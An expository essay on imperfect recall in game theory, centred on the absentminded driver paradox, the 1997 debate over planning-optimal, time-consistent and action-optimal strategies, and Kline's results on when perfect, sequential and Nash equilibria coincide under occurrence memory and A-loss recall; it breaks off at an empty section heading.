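# Kline on imperfect recall: how solution concepts come apart for the absentminded driver and other forgetful players

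## The absentminded driver: a best plan that stops looking best (1997)

J. Jude Kline is a game theorist and, according to the University of Queensland's page *Associate Professor Jeffrey Kline*, an associate professor there. In *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, Kline (2005) asks how forgetful players can be before the usual relationships between three standard equilibrium notions (Nash, sequential and perfect) fail. Each notion is a different test of whether any player could do better by playing otherwise. When players never forget, every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is Nash.

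Kline's note starts from a result about a single player by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. They had shown that the plan that is best for a forgetful person before anything happens can look like a mistake once he is carrying it out. Kline cites the result without retelling the story that made it famous, but the story is the easiest introduction to the subject.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the highway and turn off at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He knows he is absentminded. At an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second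 because he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The model rules out outside aids to memory, such as a note on the dashboard.

### Trees, information sets and forgetting

Game theorists draw such a problem as a tree. Each point where someone must choose is a decision node, with one branch for each available action, and every path through the tree leads to an endpoint with a payoff. The driver's tree has two decision nodes, the intersections, and three endpoints. An information set is a group of decision nodes that the player cannot tell apart when choosing. All the nodes in a set must have the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by which actions were available. The driver's two intersections are in a single information set.

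The driver cannot tell the two intersections apart because he forgets his own past, whereas a player in his position has usually just not seen something, such as an opponent's card. A player has perfect recall if he always remembers everything he earlier knew and did. Piccione and Rubinstein make this exact by defining a player's experience at a decision point as the list of information sets he has met and actions he took there, in order. He has perfect recall if his experience is the same at all points in the same information set. The driver's experience is "at an intersection" at the first intersection and "at an intersection, continued, at an intersection" at the second. Both points are in the same information set, so his recall is imperfect.

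The driver's kind of imperfect recall is called absentmindedness, and it occurs when one path of play passes through the same information set more than once. As Battigalli and Generoso (2021) explain in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, a player may then forget not just what he did but whether he did anything at all. The driver therefore doesn't know how many choices he has made, whereas a player with a milder form of imperfect recall may know this even if he forgets which of two doors he took or a piece of news he heard at the start. Harold Kuhn, who introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in the early 1950s, excluded absentmindedness from his definition of a game. Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* that J. R. Isbell readmitted such cases in 1957, and that the subject became widely known only after Piccione and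 Rubinstein's paper gave it its name.

A driver might remember every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth, so absentmindedness need not come from bad memory. Isbell interpreted the player as an organization rather than a forgetful individual. Its agents share the same interests and act at different moments on the same simple instructions.

### The plan made at the bar

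Suppose the driver must choose either to exit or to continue, without randomizing. He cannot tell the two intersections apart, so he will do the same thing at both. If he chooses to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets a payoff of 0, while continuing takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. He cannot get home, because that would require continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second. His best plan is therefore to continue.

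He does better with a coin. A behavior strategy is a rule giving, for each information set, the probability of each action, drawn afresh at every visit. Let p be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

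A fair coin, p = 1/2, already yields 5/4. The slope of the curve is 4 − 6p, so the payoff peaks at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. This is the planning-optimal strategy, the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before play starts. Kline calls such a strategy "optimal". Another common name is "ex ante optimal", which *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses interchangeably with "planning-optimal".

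Randomizing helps the driver only if he tosses on the road. If he tossed once at the bar, to choose between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be a weighted average of 0 and 1 and could never beat 1. Isbell proved that randomizing can raise the best expected payoff only if the player is absentminded. When no path meets an information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen at that set, so putting all the probability on the best action there never lowers the payoff, and some plan without randomizing does at least as well as every plan with it. For the driver, the same p enters twice along one path, which produces the squared term and a peak between p = 0 and p = 1. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three intersections, where the payoff is 10 for exiting at the third,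 1 for passing all three and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is then 10p² − 9p³, which peaks at about 1.83 when p = 20/27.

### Which intersection is this?

The driver sets out planning to use p = 2/3 and reaches an intersection. To review his plan there, he needs a belief about which intersection it is.

Piccione and Rubinstein mostly work with what this text calls frequency beliefs, which weight each point in an information set by how often the strategy leads there. If the driver made the same trip thousands of times, he would reach the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p of them. He would face 1 + p intersections per trip on average, one of which is the first, so the probability that he is now at the first intersection is 1/(1 + p). This is 3/5 when p = 2/3 and 1/2 when he always continues.

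This resembles Bayes' rule only in notation, because the denominator can exceed one. The driver could instead give each whole trip its ordinary probability and split that probability evenly among the intersections on it. A trip that ends at the first exit would count entirely towards the first intersection and a longer trip half towards each, so the total for the first would be 1 − p/2. At p = 1/2, the even split gives a probability of 3/4 for being at the first intersection, while frequency beliefs give 2/3.

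Piccione and Rubinstein call the alternative reasonable and take no firm view about which is right, but they show that it exposes its holder to steady losses. In their example, chance picks with equal probability between a short route that passes through the information set once and a long route that passes through it twice. Someone who splits his belief evenly between the routes accepts a bet that pays him $1.10 if he is on the short route and costs him $1 if he is not. Offered the bet at every visit, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. With frequency beliefs, he would give the short route a probability of 1/3 and refuse the bet. This is a decent argument for frequency beliefs, at least for a person who may face the same bet more than once without knowing it. The driver's problem arises under either kind of belief.

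### The plan reviewed on the road

Without the coin, the driver wants to change either plan when he reaches an intersection. If he planned to continue, which is worth 1, he gives each location probability 1/2. Exiting would bring 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it seems to be worth 2, and he wants to exit. But if he plans to exit, he must be at the first intersection, because he would never reach the second, and so continuing is better.

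For the general case, Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time-consistent if, at every information set reached, no other strategy for the rest of the game has a higher expected payoff. Kline's note extends this definition to games with several players. With perfect recall, a strategy is time-consistent exactly when it is planning-optimal, so it makes no difference whether the player decides everything at the start or waits.

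Let α be the driver's probability of being at the first intersection, and suppose he considers continuing with some new probability q from here on. If he is at the first intersection, the whole trip lies ahead and is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, he gets 1 by continuing and 4 by exiting, which comes to q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. Seen from the intersection, the new strategy is worth

α(4q − 3q²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3q).

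With α held fixed, the best q is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 where that is negative. This equals the plan's 2/3 only if α = 1, meaning the driver is certain he has not passed an intersection yet. His α is actually 3/5, which makes the best q 1/3. He then expects 8/5 from keeping to the plan and 9/5 from switching to 1/3. The plan would still not be optimal if he formed his belief by dividing each trip's probability evenly among the intersections it reaches, since α would be 2/3 and the best q would be 5/12.

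With the frequency belief α = 1/(1 + p), the formula gives (4 − 3p)/6 as the best new q. A time-consistent driver has no wish to change his strategy, so q must equal p, which gives 9p = 4. The only solution is p = 4/9, so he exits with probability 5/9 at each intersection.

| Planned probability of continuing | Worth at the bar | Belief that this is the first intersection | Best new probability of continuing |
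|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The time-consistent strategy is worth 32/27 at the start, about 1.19, which is less than the driver would get from a fair coin. So the gap runs both ways: the only planning-optimal strategy is not time-consistent, and the only time-consistent strategy is not planning-optimal. (The 1997 papers do not always keep exiting and continuing apart. The original at one point gives the optimum as exiting with probability 2/3, and the later reply has the driver continuing with probability 5/9.)

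Piccione and Rubinstein show that the gap can arise even when the best plan involves no randomizing. In a longer problem they construct, that plan is worth 1, but a player who reaches his first information set and thinks himself equally likely to be at either of its two points expects 1.5 from a different course. The gap can also arise without absentmindedness. In another of their examples, the player learns at the outset which of two things has happened and later forgets it. His plan for the later choice has to serve both cases, so while he still remembers which case he is in, he wants to abandon the plan and fix the later choice to suit that case alone.

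### Why they called it a paradox

Economists already knew that people often abandon their plans. Usually, either their tastes change along the way, as when a dieter sees the dessert trolley, or they learn something about the outcome of a chance event. The driver wants the same things on the road as he did at the bar, and he has learned nothing about any chance event. Between planning and acting, he only comes to an intersection, as he knew for certain he would.

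Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles here. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless his information or preferences have changed, so the driver would stick to his plan. The second is that a person should at every moment maximize his expected payoff given his current beliefs, which would lead the driver to depart from the plan.

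In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the first round of commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote Grove and Halpern's observation of a related oddity. At the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at the first intersection he comes to, he would turn down the same offer because the trip now looks worth 8/5. The value is higher there because every trip that pays anything passes two intersections and so counts twice among his moments of reflection, while trips that end in the disastrous area count once.

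The recalculation on the road also includes a questionable step. The driver's 2/5 chance of being at the second intersection comes from continuing with probability 2/3. When he considers lowering that probability to 1/3, he keeps the 2/5, although a driver who followed the new rule from the start would reach the second intersection less often. Piccione and Rubinstein recognize this and mention, as one possible resolution, that expected-utility reasoning may not apply here. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the person does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first.

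They called committing to the planning optimum "obviously the normative rule of behavior" and did not recommend exiting with probability 5/9. They had no settled view of how to resolve the paradox, but they rejected the idea that letting the driver randomize resolves it. In their reply, they insist that the paradox is fully present when the driver cannot randomize, because rationality is always relative to a given set of options, and that set need not include a random device.

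The reply adds a variant in which a computer program works out the rational strategy at each intersection. The driver then types Y to carry it out or N to replace it, from then on, with a fixed probability of continuing. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement is 1/3, N has the higher expected payoff, even though a rational driver with a rational program should surely type Y whatever the replacement is. Only when the program recommends 4/9 does no replacement have a higher expected payoff.

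Typing N changes what the driver will do at this intersection and at any later one, and the definition of time consistency also assumes that he can change both. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, they assume that he can change only his move at the current intersection.

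## The 1997 replies: changing one move or changing the whole plan

Aumann and colleagues argue that at an intersection the driver decides only what to do there. He cannot settle now what he will do at the next intersection, or undo what he did at the last one. But he knows that the two look the same to him, so he will reason the same way at both. In their analysis, he therefore treats his probability p of continuing at the other intersection as fixed and asks what is best at this one. If continuing with probability p is a best choice here too, p is action-optimal. In general, a strategy is action-optimal if, at every information set it reaches, changing only the present move would not raise the expected payoff.

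Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same requirement in their original paper, where they call it modified multiself consistency and credit conversations with Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape it. The name goes back to R. H. Strotz, who in 1956 analyzed people with inconsistent plans as if each person were a series of selves, one for each information set, each taking the others' behavior as given. The driver has only one information set. If a single self occupies it, he expects to follow any new rule at every visit, and the answer is again p = 4/9. In the modified version, a "twin-self" will follow the original plan at any later visit, whatever the driver does now.

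At p = 2/3, the driver's frequency belief that he is at the first intersection is 3/5. Exiting yields 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first, he reaches the second, and his twin there exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. Continuing at the second yields 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he gains nothing by changing his move. At the time-consistent p = 4/9, he would gain by changing his move, since continuing would be worth 28/13 and exiting only 16/13.

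The success of 2/3 is unsatisfying because, if both moves are worth 8/5, so is every mixture of them, and nothing at the intersection favors 2/3 over any other probability. Schwarz (2008) makes this objection in *The Absentminded Driver*, and Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* also raises the question of how the driver gets from indifference to 2/3. If he already has an action-optimal plan, he has no reason to leave it, but action-optimality doesn't give him a way to find one.

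### Why the best plan always passes

For any p, exiting now is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing now is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). The gain from continuing rather than exiting is

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The numerator is the slope of the planning payoff 4p − 3p². The denominator is the average number of intersections per trip.

To see why the slope appears here, suppose the driver at the bar raises p slightly. On every trip he reaches the first intersection, where continuing beats exiting by 4 − 3p. On a fraction p of trips he reaches the second, where continuing is worse by 3. The slope is the sum of these differences, each weighted by how often he reaches that intersection, which gives (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. On the road he adds up the same differences but weights them by his beliefs. Frequency beliefs are the same reach rates divided by 1 + p. Unlike a change to one move, raising p at the bar also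 changes both moves on the same trip, but this joint effect is proportional to the square of the change in p, so it doesn't affect the slope.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove in general that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal (Proposition 3). The planning payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the player's actions. If another action at an information set did better than one he is using, he could raise his planning payoff by shifting a little probability from the worse action to the better one, so his strategy would not be planning-optimal.

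A best behavior strategy always exists, so at least one strategy passes the test. This would still be true if the first exit led to another motel worth 1. The planning payoff would then be 1 + 3p − 3p², which peaks at p = 1/2, and p = 1/2 is action-optimal. Schwarz is therefore mistaken when he says in a footnote that no strategy would pass in this case.

The proof relies on small changes in probability, so it does not apply to a driver who cannot randomize. Whichever plan he chooses, he still wants to depart from it at an intersection, even if he can change only his present move, so neither of his two strategies is action-optimal. Aumann and colleagues consider this case uninteresting, but Piccione and Rubinstein disagree.

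The result also assumes that information sets form a partition, meaning that each decision point belongs to exactly one of them. Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this assumption and constructs a problem in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein mention the kind of forgetting that breaks the partition, in which a driver would recognize the first intersection but at the second could not tell which of the two he had reached. The slope argument requires the points where the driver thinks he might be to be exactly the points where he must use the same p. Without a partition, these sets can differ. Board also shows that a player with more information may do worse than one with less.

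### Plans that pass without being best

A slope of zero can mark the bottom of a valley as well as the top of a hill. Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The planning payoff is then

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²,

with slope 4p − 1. At p = 0 the slope is negative, so a driver who plans to exit has no wish to continue. At p = 1 it is positive, so a driver who plans to continue has no wish to exit. At p = 1/4 it is zero, and each move is worth 4/5. All three strategies are action-optimal, though they are worth 1, 2 and 7/8 at the bar. Only p = 1 is planning-optimal, and p = 1/4 is the worst strategy the driver has.

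The whole-plan test works better here. If a driver who planned p = 0 or p = 1/4 could change what he does at this and any later intersection, he would switch to continuing always, for a payoff of 2, so only p = 1 is time-consistent. In the original problem, however, the whole-plan test is the one that rejects the driver's best strategy.

Aumann and colleagues knew that action-optimal strategies could be inferior to the best plan. dadadarren (2021) discusses their example in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A road has three exits that pay 7, 0 and 22, and driving past all of them pays 2. If the driver continues at each intersection with probability p, the planning payoff is 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³, and p = 0, 7/30 and 1/2 are all action-optimal. The best plan is p = 0, worth 7, while p = 1/2 is worth 6.5. But a driver who follows p = 1/2 expects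 50/7, about 7.14, when he is at an intersection. dadadarren asks why he shouldn't choose 1/2 on the road, where it looks better than the 7 he gets from p = 0.

Aumann and colleagues answer that an absentminded driver can coordinate his moves only at the planning stage, and dadadarren finds this ad hoc. A simpler reason to distrust the comparison is that 50/7 is an average over intersections, and a driver who uses p = 1/2 passes more intersections on longer trips, which also tend to have higher payoffs. A driver who has been following p = 0 can only be at the first intersection, and switching to p = 1/2 from there would yield 6.5.

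The converse can also fail without absentmindedness. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, a player chooses L or R, forgets which he chose, and then chooses l or r. Suppose L followed by l gives a payoff of 1, R followed by r gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. The best plan is R and r. But if the player has planned L and l, switching to R gives a mismatch, because he will still choose l later. At the later choice he believes he chose L, so he expects switching to r to give a mismatch too. He has to change both moves to reach the better plan, but under action-optimality he can change only one at a time. With perfect recall, he would know he had chosen R and follow it with r.

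*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a version of this example in which the better pair also has a payoff of 2, and notes that this payoff could be arbitrarily large. The player could therefore be stuck on the worse pair however much he was giving up. This difficulty does not arise in the model in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, where a negotiator who does not know how long the bargaining has gone on faces a version of the driver's problem in which the other side's offers may be random. The equilibria in that model are the same whether he reasons move by move or commits to a plan at the start.

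### What the beliefs contribute

The match between the slope and the gain from changing one move depends on frequency beliefs. If each trip's probability is instead split evenly among the intersections it reaches, the driver is at the first intersection with probability 1 − p/2. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs Z-consistent, after Z, their symbol for the set of endpoints. With his best plan of p = 2/3, he then believes he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3. He would want to continue for certain, so his best plan is not action-optimal under these beliefs.

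With Z-consistent beliefs, the gain from continuing at this intersection alone is

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3p/2 = 4 − 13p/2 + 3p²/2,

which is zero at p = (13 − √73)/6, about 0.743. If the driver may change the whole plan, he has no wish to do so when 6p² − 19p + 8 = 0, which gives p = 1/2. These two figures are this text's own calculation, although Schwarz has the first as the point at which a driver with such beliefs switches between wanting to continue for certain and wanting to exit for certain.

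| Beliefs | Stable p if the whole plan may change | Stable p if only the present move may change |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Z-consistent | 1/2 | about 0.743 |

Only one of the four combinations gives the planning optimum, so Aumann and colleagues need frequency beliefs as well as their assumption about what the driver controls. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) defends these beliefs separately, using the example of an absentminded passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, whatever he does. At the start and at every intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, under frequency beliefs, it is 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average.

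The passenger gains an average of $5 per trip if he buys a ticket at every intersection, although it seems odd that he should start buying there when he knew he would reach one. Half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winning tickets. Only the long trips can win, and he buys twice on those. He would break even at a price of $33.33, which is also the ticket's value to him at an intersection if he holds frequency beliefs. Under the even split, he would value the ticket at $31.25 and turn down an offer at $32, although buying at that price makes money on average.

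Schwarz defends the even split by changing another step. On his view, a driver who divides his belief evenly must also revise the chance that his coin will land on "continue", given that he is at the first intersection, from p to p/(2 − p). At an intersection, the driver then values a trip at exactly 4p − 3p², as he did at the bar, and the paradox disappears. But if he were told that he was at the first intersection, he would give a fair coin he had not yet tossed only a 1/3 chance of landing on "continue", which is a strange belief.

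### What the driver controls

In their reply to the commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the proposals by whether the driver plans before he sets out and whether he can control at one moment what he will do later. Aumann and colleagues assume that he plans but has no control over his later moves. They challenge Piccione and Rubinstein to produce an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises.

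Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the driver's decision tree is badly formulated because no information set should contain two decision points on one path. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe his alternative, the driver becomes two agents with the same interests, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behavior as given. If they continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3.

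But the two agents have another equilibrium, in which one always continues and the other always exits. Half the time the one who continues acts first and they get home, so the average payoff is 2. The driver cannot get this payoff, because he must use the same p at both intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has described a different problem. They also doubt that anyone in the driver's position would think of himself as two independent agents.

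As Piccione and Rubinstein report it, Joseph Halpern keeps the planning stage and lets the driver change the whole plan, but assumes that he reviews it only at the first intersection. The driver then knows where he is, and 2/3 remains best. One justification is that a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that he has had no earlier chance to do so. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should not also infer something from not wanting to change it.

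Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, takes a position between letting a player change one move and letting him change his whole plan. In Battigalli's example, the player can stop with 3 or continue. If he continues, he learns which of two equally likely cases holds, and can then stop with 2 or continue again. If he continues again, he forgets which case holds and must choose Left or Right. Left yields 5 in the first case, Right yields 6 in the second, and the wrong choice yields 0. The best plan, with an expected payoff of 4, is to continue at the start, then stop with 2 in the first case, and continue and choose Right in the second.

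Under the whole-plan test, the player should abandon this plan in the first case, risk the 2 and go Left to get 5. Battigalli finds this hard to make sense of, because the player will have forgotten what he saw by the time he chooses a direction. His plan was to take the risk only in the second case, so he will assume he is in that case and choose Right, which gives him 0.

Battigalli therefore lets a player change his present move and his moves at any later information sets that the original plan would never reach. At later information sets that the plan does reach, he expects to follow it, because he will not notice that he has departed from it. Battigalli calls a strategy constrained time-consistent if the player never expects to gain from such a change. With perfect recall, these are exactly the time-consistent strategies. With imperfect recall, every planning-optimal strategy is constrained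 time-consistent, and every constrained time-consistent strategy is action-optimal. The driver always reaches his only information set, so for him constrained time consistency is equivalent to action-optimality.

In other cases, Battigalli's test is stricter than action-optimality. Suppose the player in his example plans to take the 3, and would keep the 2 in either case if he played on. This plan is action-optimal, because playing on would bring him only 2. But the plan never reaches the later choices, so Battigalli lets him revise those too, and by playing on he can then expect 4. Some inferior plans still pass the test. If the player plans to play on, risk the 2 only in the first case and choose Left, he expects 3.5, and no revision that Battigalli allows would improve on that.

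Piccione and Rubinstein accept this reading for a team whose members cannot communicate, but not for every case of forgetting. They imagine an officer who can see a battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery. He may still be able to send an order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember what he decided to do about it. If Battigalli's player can remember his decision in this way, he really could risk the 2 and go Left.

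Piccione and Rubinstein give Aumann and colleagues a similar answer. Aumann and colleagues had called control over a later move a "mysterious psychic process". In reply, Piccione and Rubinstein ask what process leads a driver to believe that a change he makes now will not affect what he does when he faces identical circumstances again. *Imperfect-Recall Games* connects this disagreement to causal and evidential decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice.

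Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that no single reading is required. The tree does not specify when the driver decides, whether he can revise a decision, or whether a revision will last. None of this would matter if he had perfect recall. They agree with the economist Barton Lipman, who had objected to the idea that there is one true way to model a forgetful person. Kline kept the whole-plan definition of time consistency and asked how much a player must remember for it to coincide with planning optimality.

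## Kline's results: which kinds of forgetting keep the concepts in line (2002 and 2005)

Perfect recall guarantees that time consistency and planning optimality agree, but weaker conditions are enough. Suppose a traveler took one of two roads this morning and cannot remember which. He can work out the answer from his plan if he chose the road himself, but not if a bridge closure determined his route. Kline uses two memory conditions based on this difference. Both concern only the game tree and its information sets, so one can check them without knowing the payoffs.

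### Occurrence memory and A-loss recall

A player has occurrence memory if he always remembers which of his information sets he has passed, though he may forget what he did there. Kline takes the condition from Okada's *Complete inflation and perfect recall in extensive games* (1987). Let u and v be information sets of the same player, and write v ≺ x when the path to the point x passes through v. The player has occurrence memory if, for every such u and v and any two points x and y in u,

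if v ≺ x, then v ≺ y.

The player in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3 chooses L or R and then forgets which. He has occurrence memory because both points where he could be making his later choice come after the same earlier decision point.

A-loss recall is weaker. It comes from Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*. Write v·c ≺ x when the path to x passes through v and takes action c there. A player has A-loss recall if, whenever v·c ≺ x and y is another point in the same information set as x, either

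v·c ≺ y,

or, for some information set w of his and two different actions d and e,

w·d ≺ x and w·e ≺ y.

In the first case he has forgotten nothing about v, since he took the same action there on both paths. In the second he may have forgotten a good deal, including whether he was ever at v, but he has also forgotten one of his own actions, and remembering it would tell him whether he was at x or y.

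Suppose the coast road passes an inn where the traveler must decide whether to stop, and the inland road does not. The roads meet at a junction, and by then he has forgotten which one he took. He lacks occurrence memory because the inn is on only one of the roads. He still has A-loss recall if he chose the road himself, but not if chance chose it.

Occurrence memory implies A-loss recall. A player who passed v on the way to both x and y either took the same action there on both paths, which satisfies the first alternative, or took different actions, which satisfies the second with w = v.

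The absentminded driver fails both conditions. His only information set contains both intersections. That set comes before the second intersection, which he reaches by continuing, but nothing comes before the first, so neither alternative can hold. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, note that A-loss recall rules out absentmindedness in general.

Kline's 2005 note uses the definition of a game from Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), which, like Kuhn's, excludes absentmindedness. The driver's problem is therefore not a game in the note's sense, and Kline studies milder forgetting than the driver's, using the whole-plan test from the 1997 debate.

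### How much memory the whole-plan test needs

*Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (Kline, 2002) shows that if a single player has A-loss recall, his time-consistent strategies are exactly his planning-optimal ones. Without A-loss recall, some assignment of payoffs to the endpoints makes the two sets of strategies differ.

The equivalence may still hold with other payoffs on the same tree. The driver who gets 2 for passing both exits remembers no more than the original driver, but both tests select the same strategy for him.

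Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the equivalence under a stronger condition. They rule out absentmindedness and require that, whenever the paths to two points in the same information set separate at a chance move, the player has passed the same information sets on both paths. Kline describes this as occurrence memory, but it is somewhat broader, because it doesn't restrict points whose paths separate at one of the player's own moves. A-loss recall is broader still, because it allows the player to have passed different information sets on paths that separate at a chance move, provided that any such difference comes with a difference in what he did.

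Their proof helps explain why a player can forget his own actions without harm. Suppose his strategy is planning-optimal, but at some information set X he would gain by switching to another. If he could tell at every later point whether he had been through X, he could switch from X onward and keep to the old plan everywhere else, which would raise his expected payoff at the start. Since he is not absentminded, some plan without randomizing does at least as well, and such a plan fixes everything he does. If an information set mixes points after X with other points, and the two kinds differ in his own earlier actions, the plan can lead him to only one kind. He can therefore follow the better plan without the extra memory, so his original strategy was not planning-optimal.

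The argument fails when the two kinds of points differ only in the outcome of a chance move, because a single plan can then lead to both. For instance, the player in Piccione and Rubinstein's other example learns some news and later forgets it, and he cannot infer the news from his plan, whichever plan he chose.

A-loss recall has a similar role in the earlier work on strategies. A mixed strategy is a random choice, made once at the start, among complete plans that do not randomize. Kaneko and Kline show that the information carried by mixed strategies fully makes up for a player's lack of perfect recall exactly when the player has A-loss recall. A player who randomizes afresh at each information set does not get this benefit, because knowing the probability with which he chose the coast road does not tell him whether he took it.

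### From one player to several

With several players, a planning-optimal strategy is replaced by a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is planning-optimal given the others' strategies. Nash equilibrium depends on expected payoffs at the start of the game, so it places little restriction on behavior at information sets that nobody expects to reach. The other two notions do restrict behavior there, in different ways.

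A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs at every information set. Given those beliefs, each player's strategy must be optimal for the rest of the game at each of his information sets, including those that play never reaches. The strategies determine the beliefs at the information sets that play reaches. At the others, the beliefs must be limits of those players would hold under strategies that give every action positive probability and converge to the equilibrium strategies.

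Selten's perfect equilibrium allows for mistakes by using perturbed games, in which a player must give every action at least some small minimum probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

In Theorem 1 of the note, Kline proves that if every player has occurrence memory, every perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium for some system of beliefs. The theorem's second part is that if every player has A-loss recall, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whatever the players remember, because Selten's proof doesn't rely on perfect recall. The converses of all three results fail even when every player has perfect recall.

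| Players' memory | Is every perfect equilibrium sequential? | Is every sequential equilibrium Nash? | Is every perfect equilibrium Nash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A-loss recall | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker than A-loss recall | Not always | Not always | Yes |

To prove the first part, Kline starts from the perturbed games whose Nash equilibria approach the perfect equilibrium. Every information set in those games is reached with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at each one. Kline then picks a sequence of these games along which the beliefs converge and uses their limits as the beliefs of the sequential equilibrium.

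The last step is to show that each player does best for the rest of the game at any information set u. In a perturbed game, no permitted change of strategy raises his payoff for the whole game, and this includes changes made only at u and at his information sets after u. If he has occurrence memory, every point in those later sets comes after u, so these changes cannot affect any path that misses u or the probability of reaching any point in u. The payoff from paths that miss u therefore cancels from the comparison, and dividing the rest by the probability of reaching u gives his expected payoff at u. So no such change can raise his expected payoff at u, and this remains true in the limit.

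Kline proves the second part using time consistency. In a sequential equilibrium, the strategies determine the beliefs at every information set that play reaches, and the player there has no better strategy for the rest of the game. The equilibrium is therefore time-consistent, whatever the players forget. Kline then applies the 2002 result to each player, holding the others' strategies fixed. Under A-loss recall, each player's time-consistent strategy is planning-optimal against the others' strategies, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

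### A traveler with no sequential equilibrium

Kline uses a one-player game to show that A-loss recall is not enough for the first part of the theorem to hold. The note presents the game abstractly, but the game fits the story of the traveler who chooses between the coast road and the inland road. The payoffs here are reconstructed to agree with the results Kline reports.

| Road | Stop at the inn | Reach the junction and turn left | Reach the junction and turn right |
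|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Inland | No inn | 0 | 4 |

At the junction the traveler cannot tell which road he came by, so he must use the same rule for both. His best plan is to go inland and turn right, which gives him a payoff of 4. This plan never takes him to the inn, so what he intends to do there makes no difference at the planning stage.

His choice at the inn matters once he can make small mistakes. If he occasionally takes the coast road by accident and almost always turns right at the junction, stopping at the inn is worth 2 and driving on is worth close to 0. The only perfect equilibrium is therefore to go inland, stop at the inn if he ever reaches it, and turn right at the junction.

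This is not a sequential equilibrium. At the inn, the definition lets him reconsider everything he will do from there on, and he could drive on and turn left to get 3 instead of 2. Different beliefs would not change this, because the inn is a single point, so he knows where he is.

No other strategy passes this test either. At the inn, he does best for the rest of the journey only if he drives on and turns left, but at the start he does best only if he goes inland and turns right. No single rule at the junction can meet both conditions, so the game has no sequential equilibrium.

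The requirement at the inn assumes that the traveler can control his later moves, a point disputed in the 1997 debate. He would have to turn left because of what he decided at the inn, even though he had forgotten being there. Kline applies the standard definition unchanged, though Hillas and Kvasov later argued that it is inappropriate for forgetful players.

A perfect equilibrium, by contrast, exists in every one-player game. Selten used perfect recall only to show that each perturbed game has a Nash equilibrium, which for a single player is just a best permitted strategy. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, Isbell and Kuhn had shown that games with several forgetful players may lack even a Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies.

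### When chance picks the road

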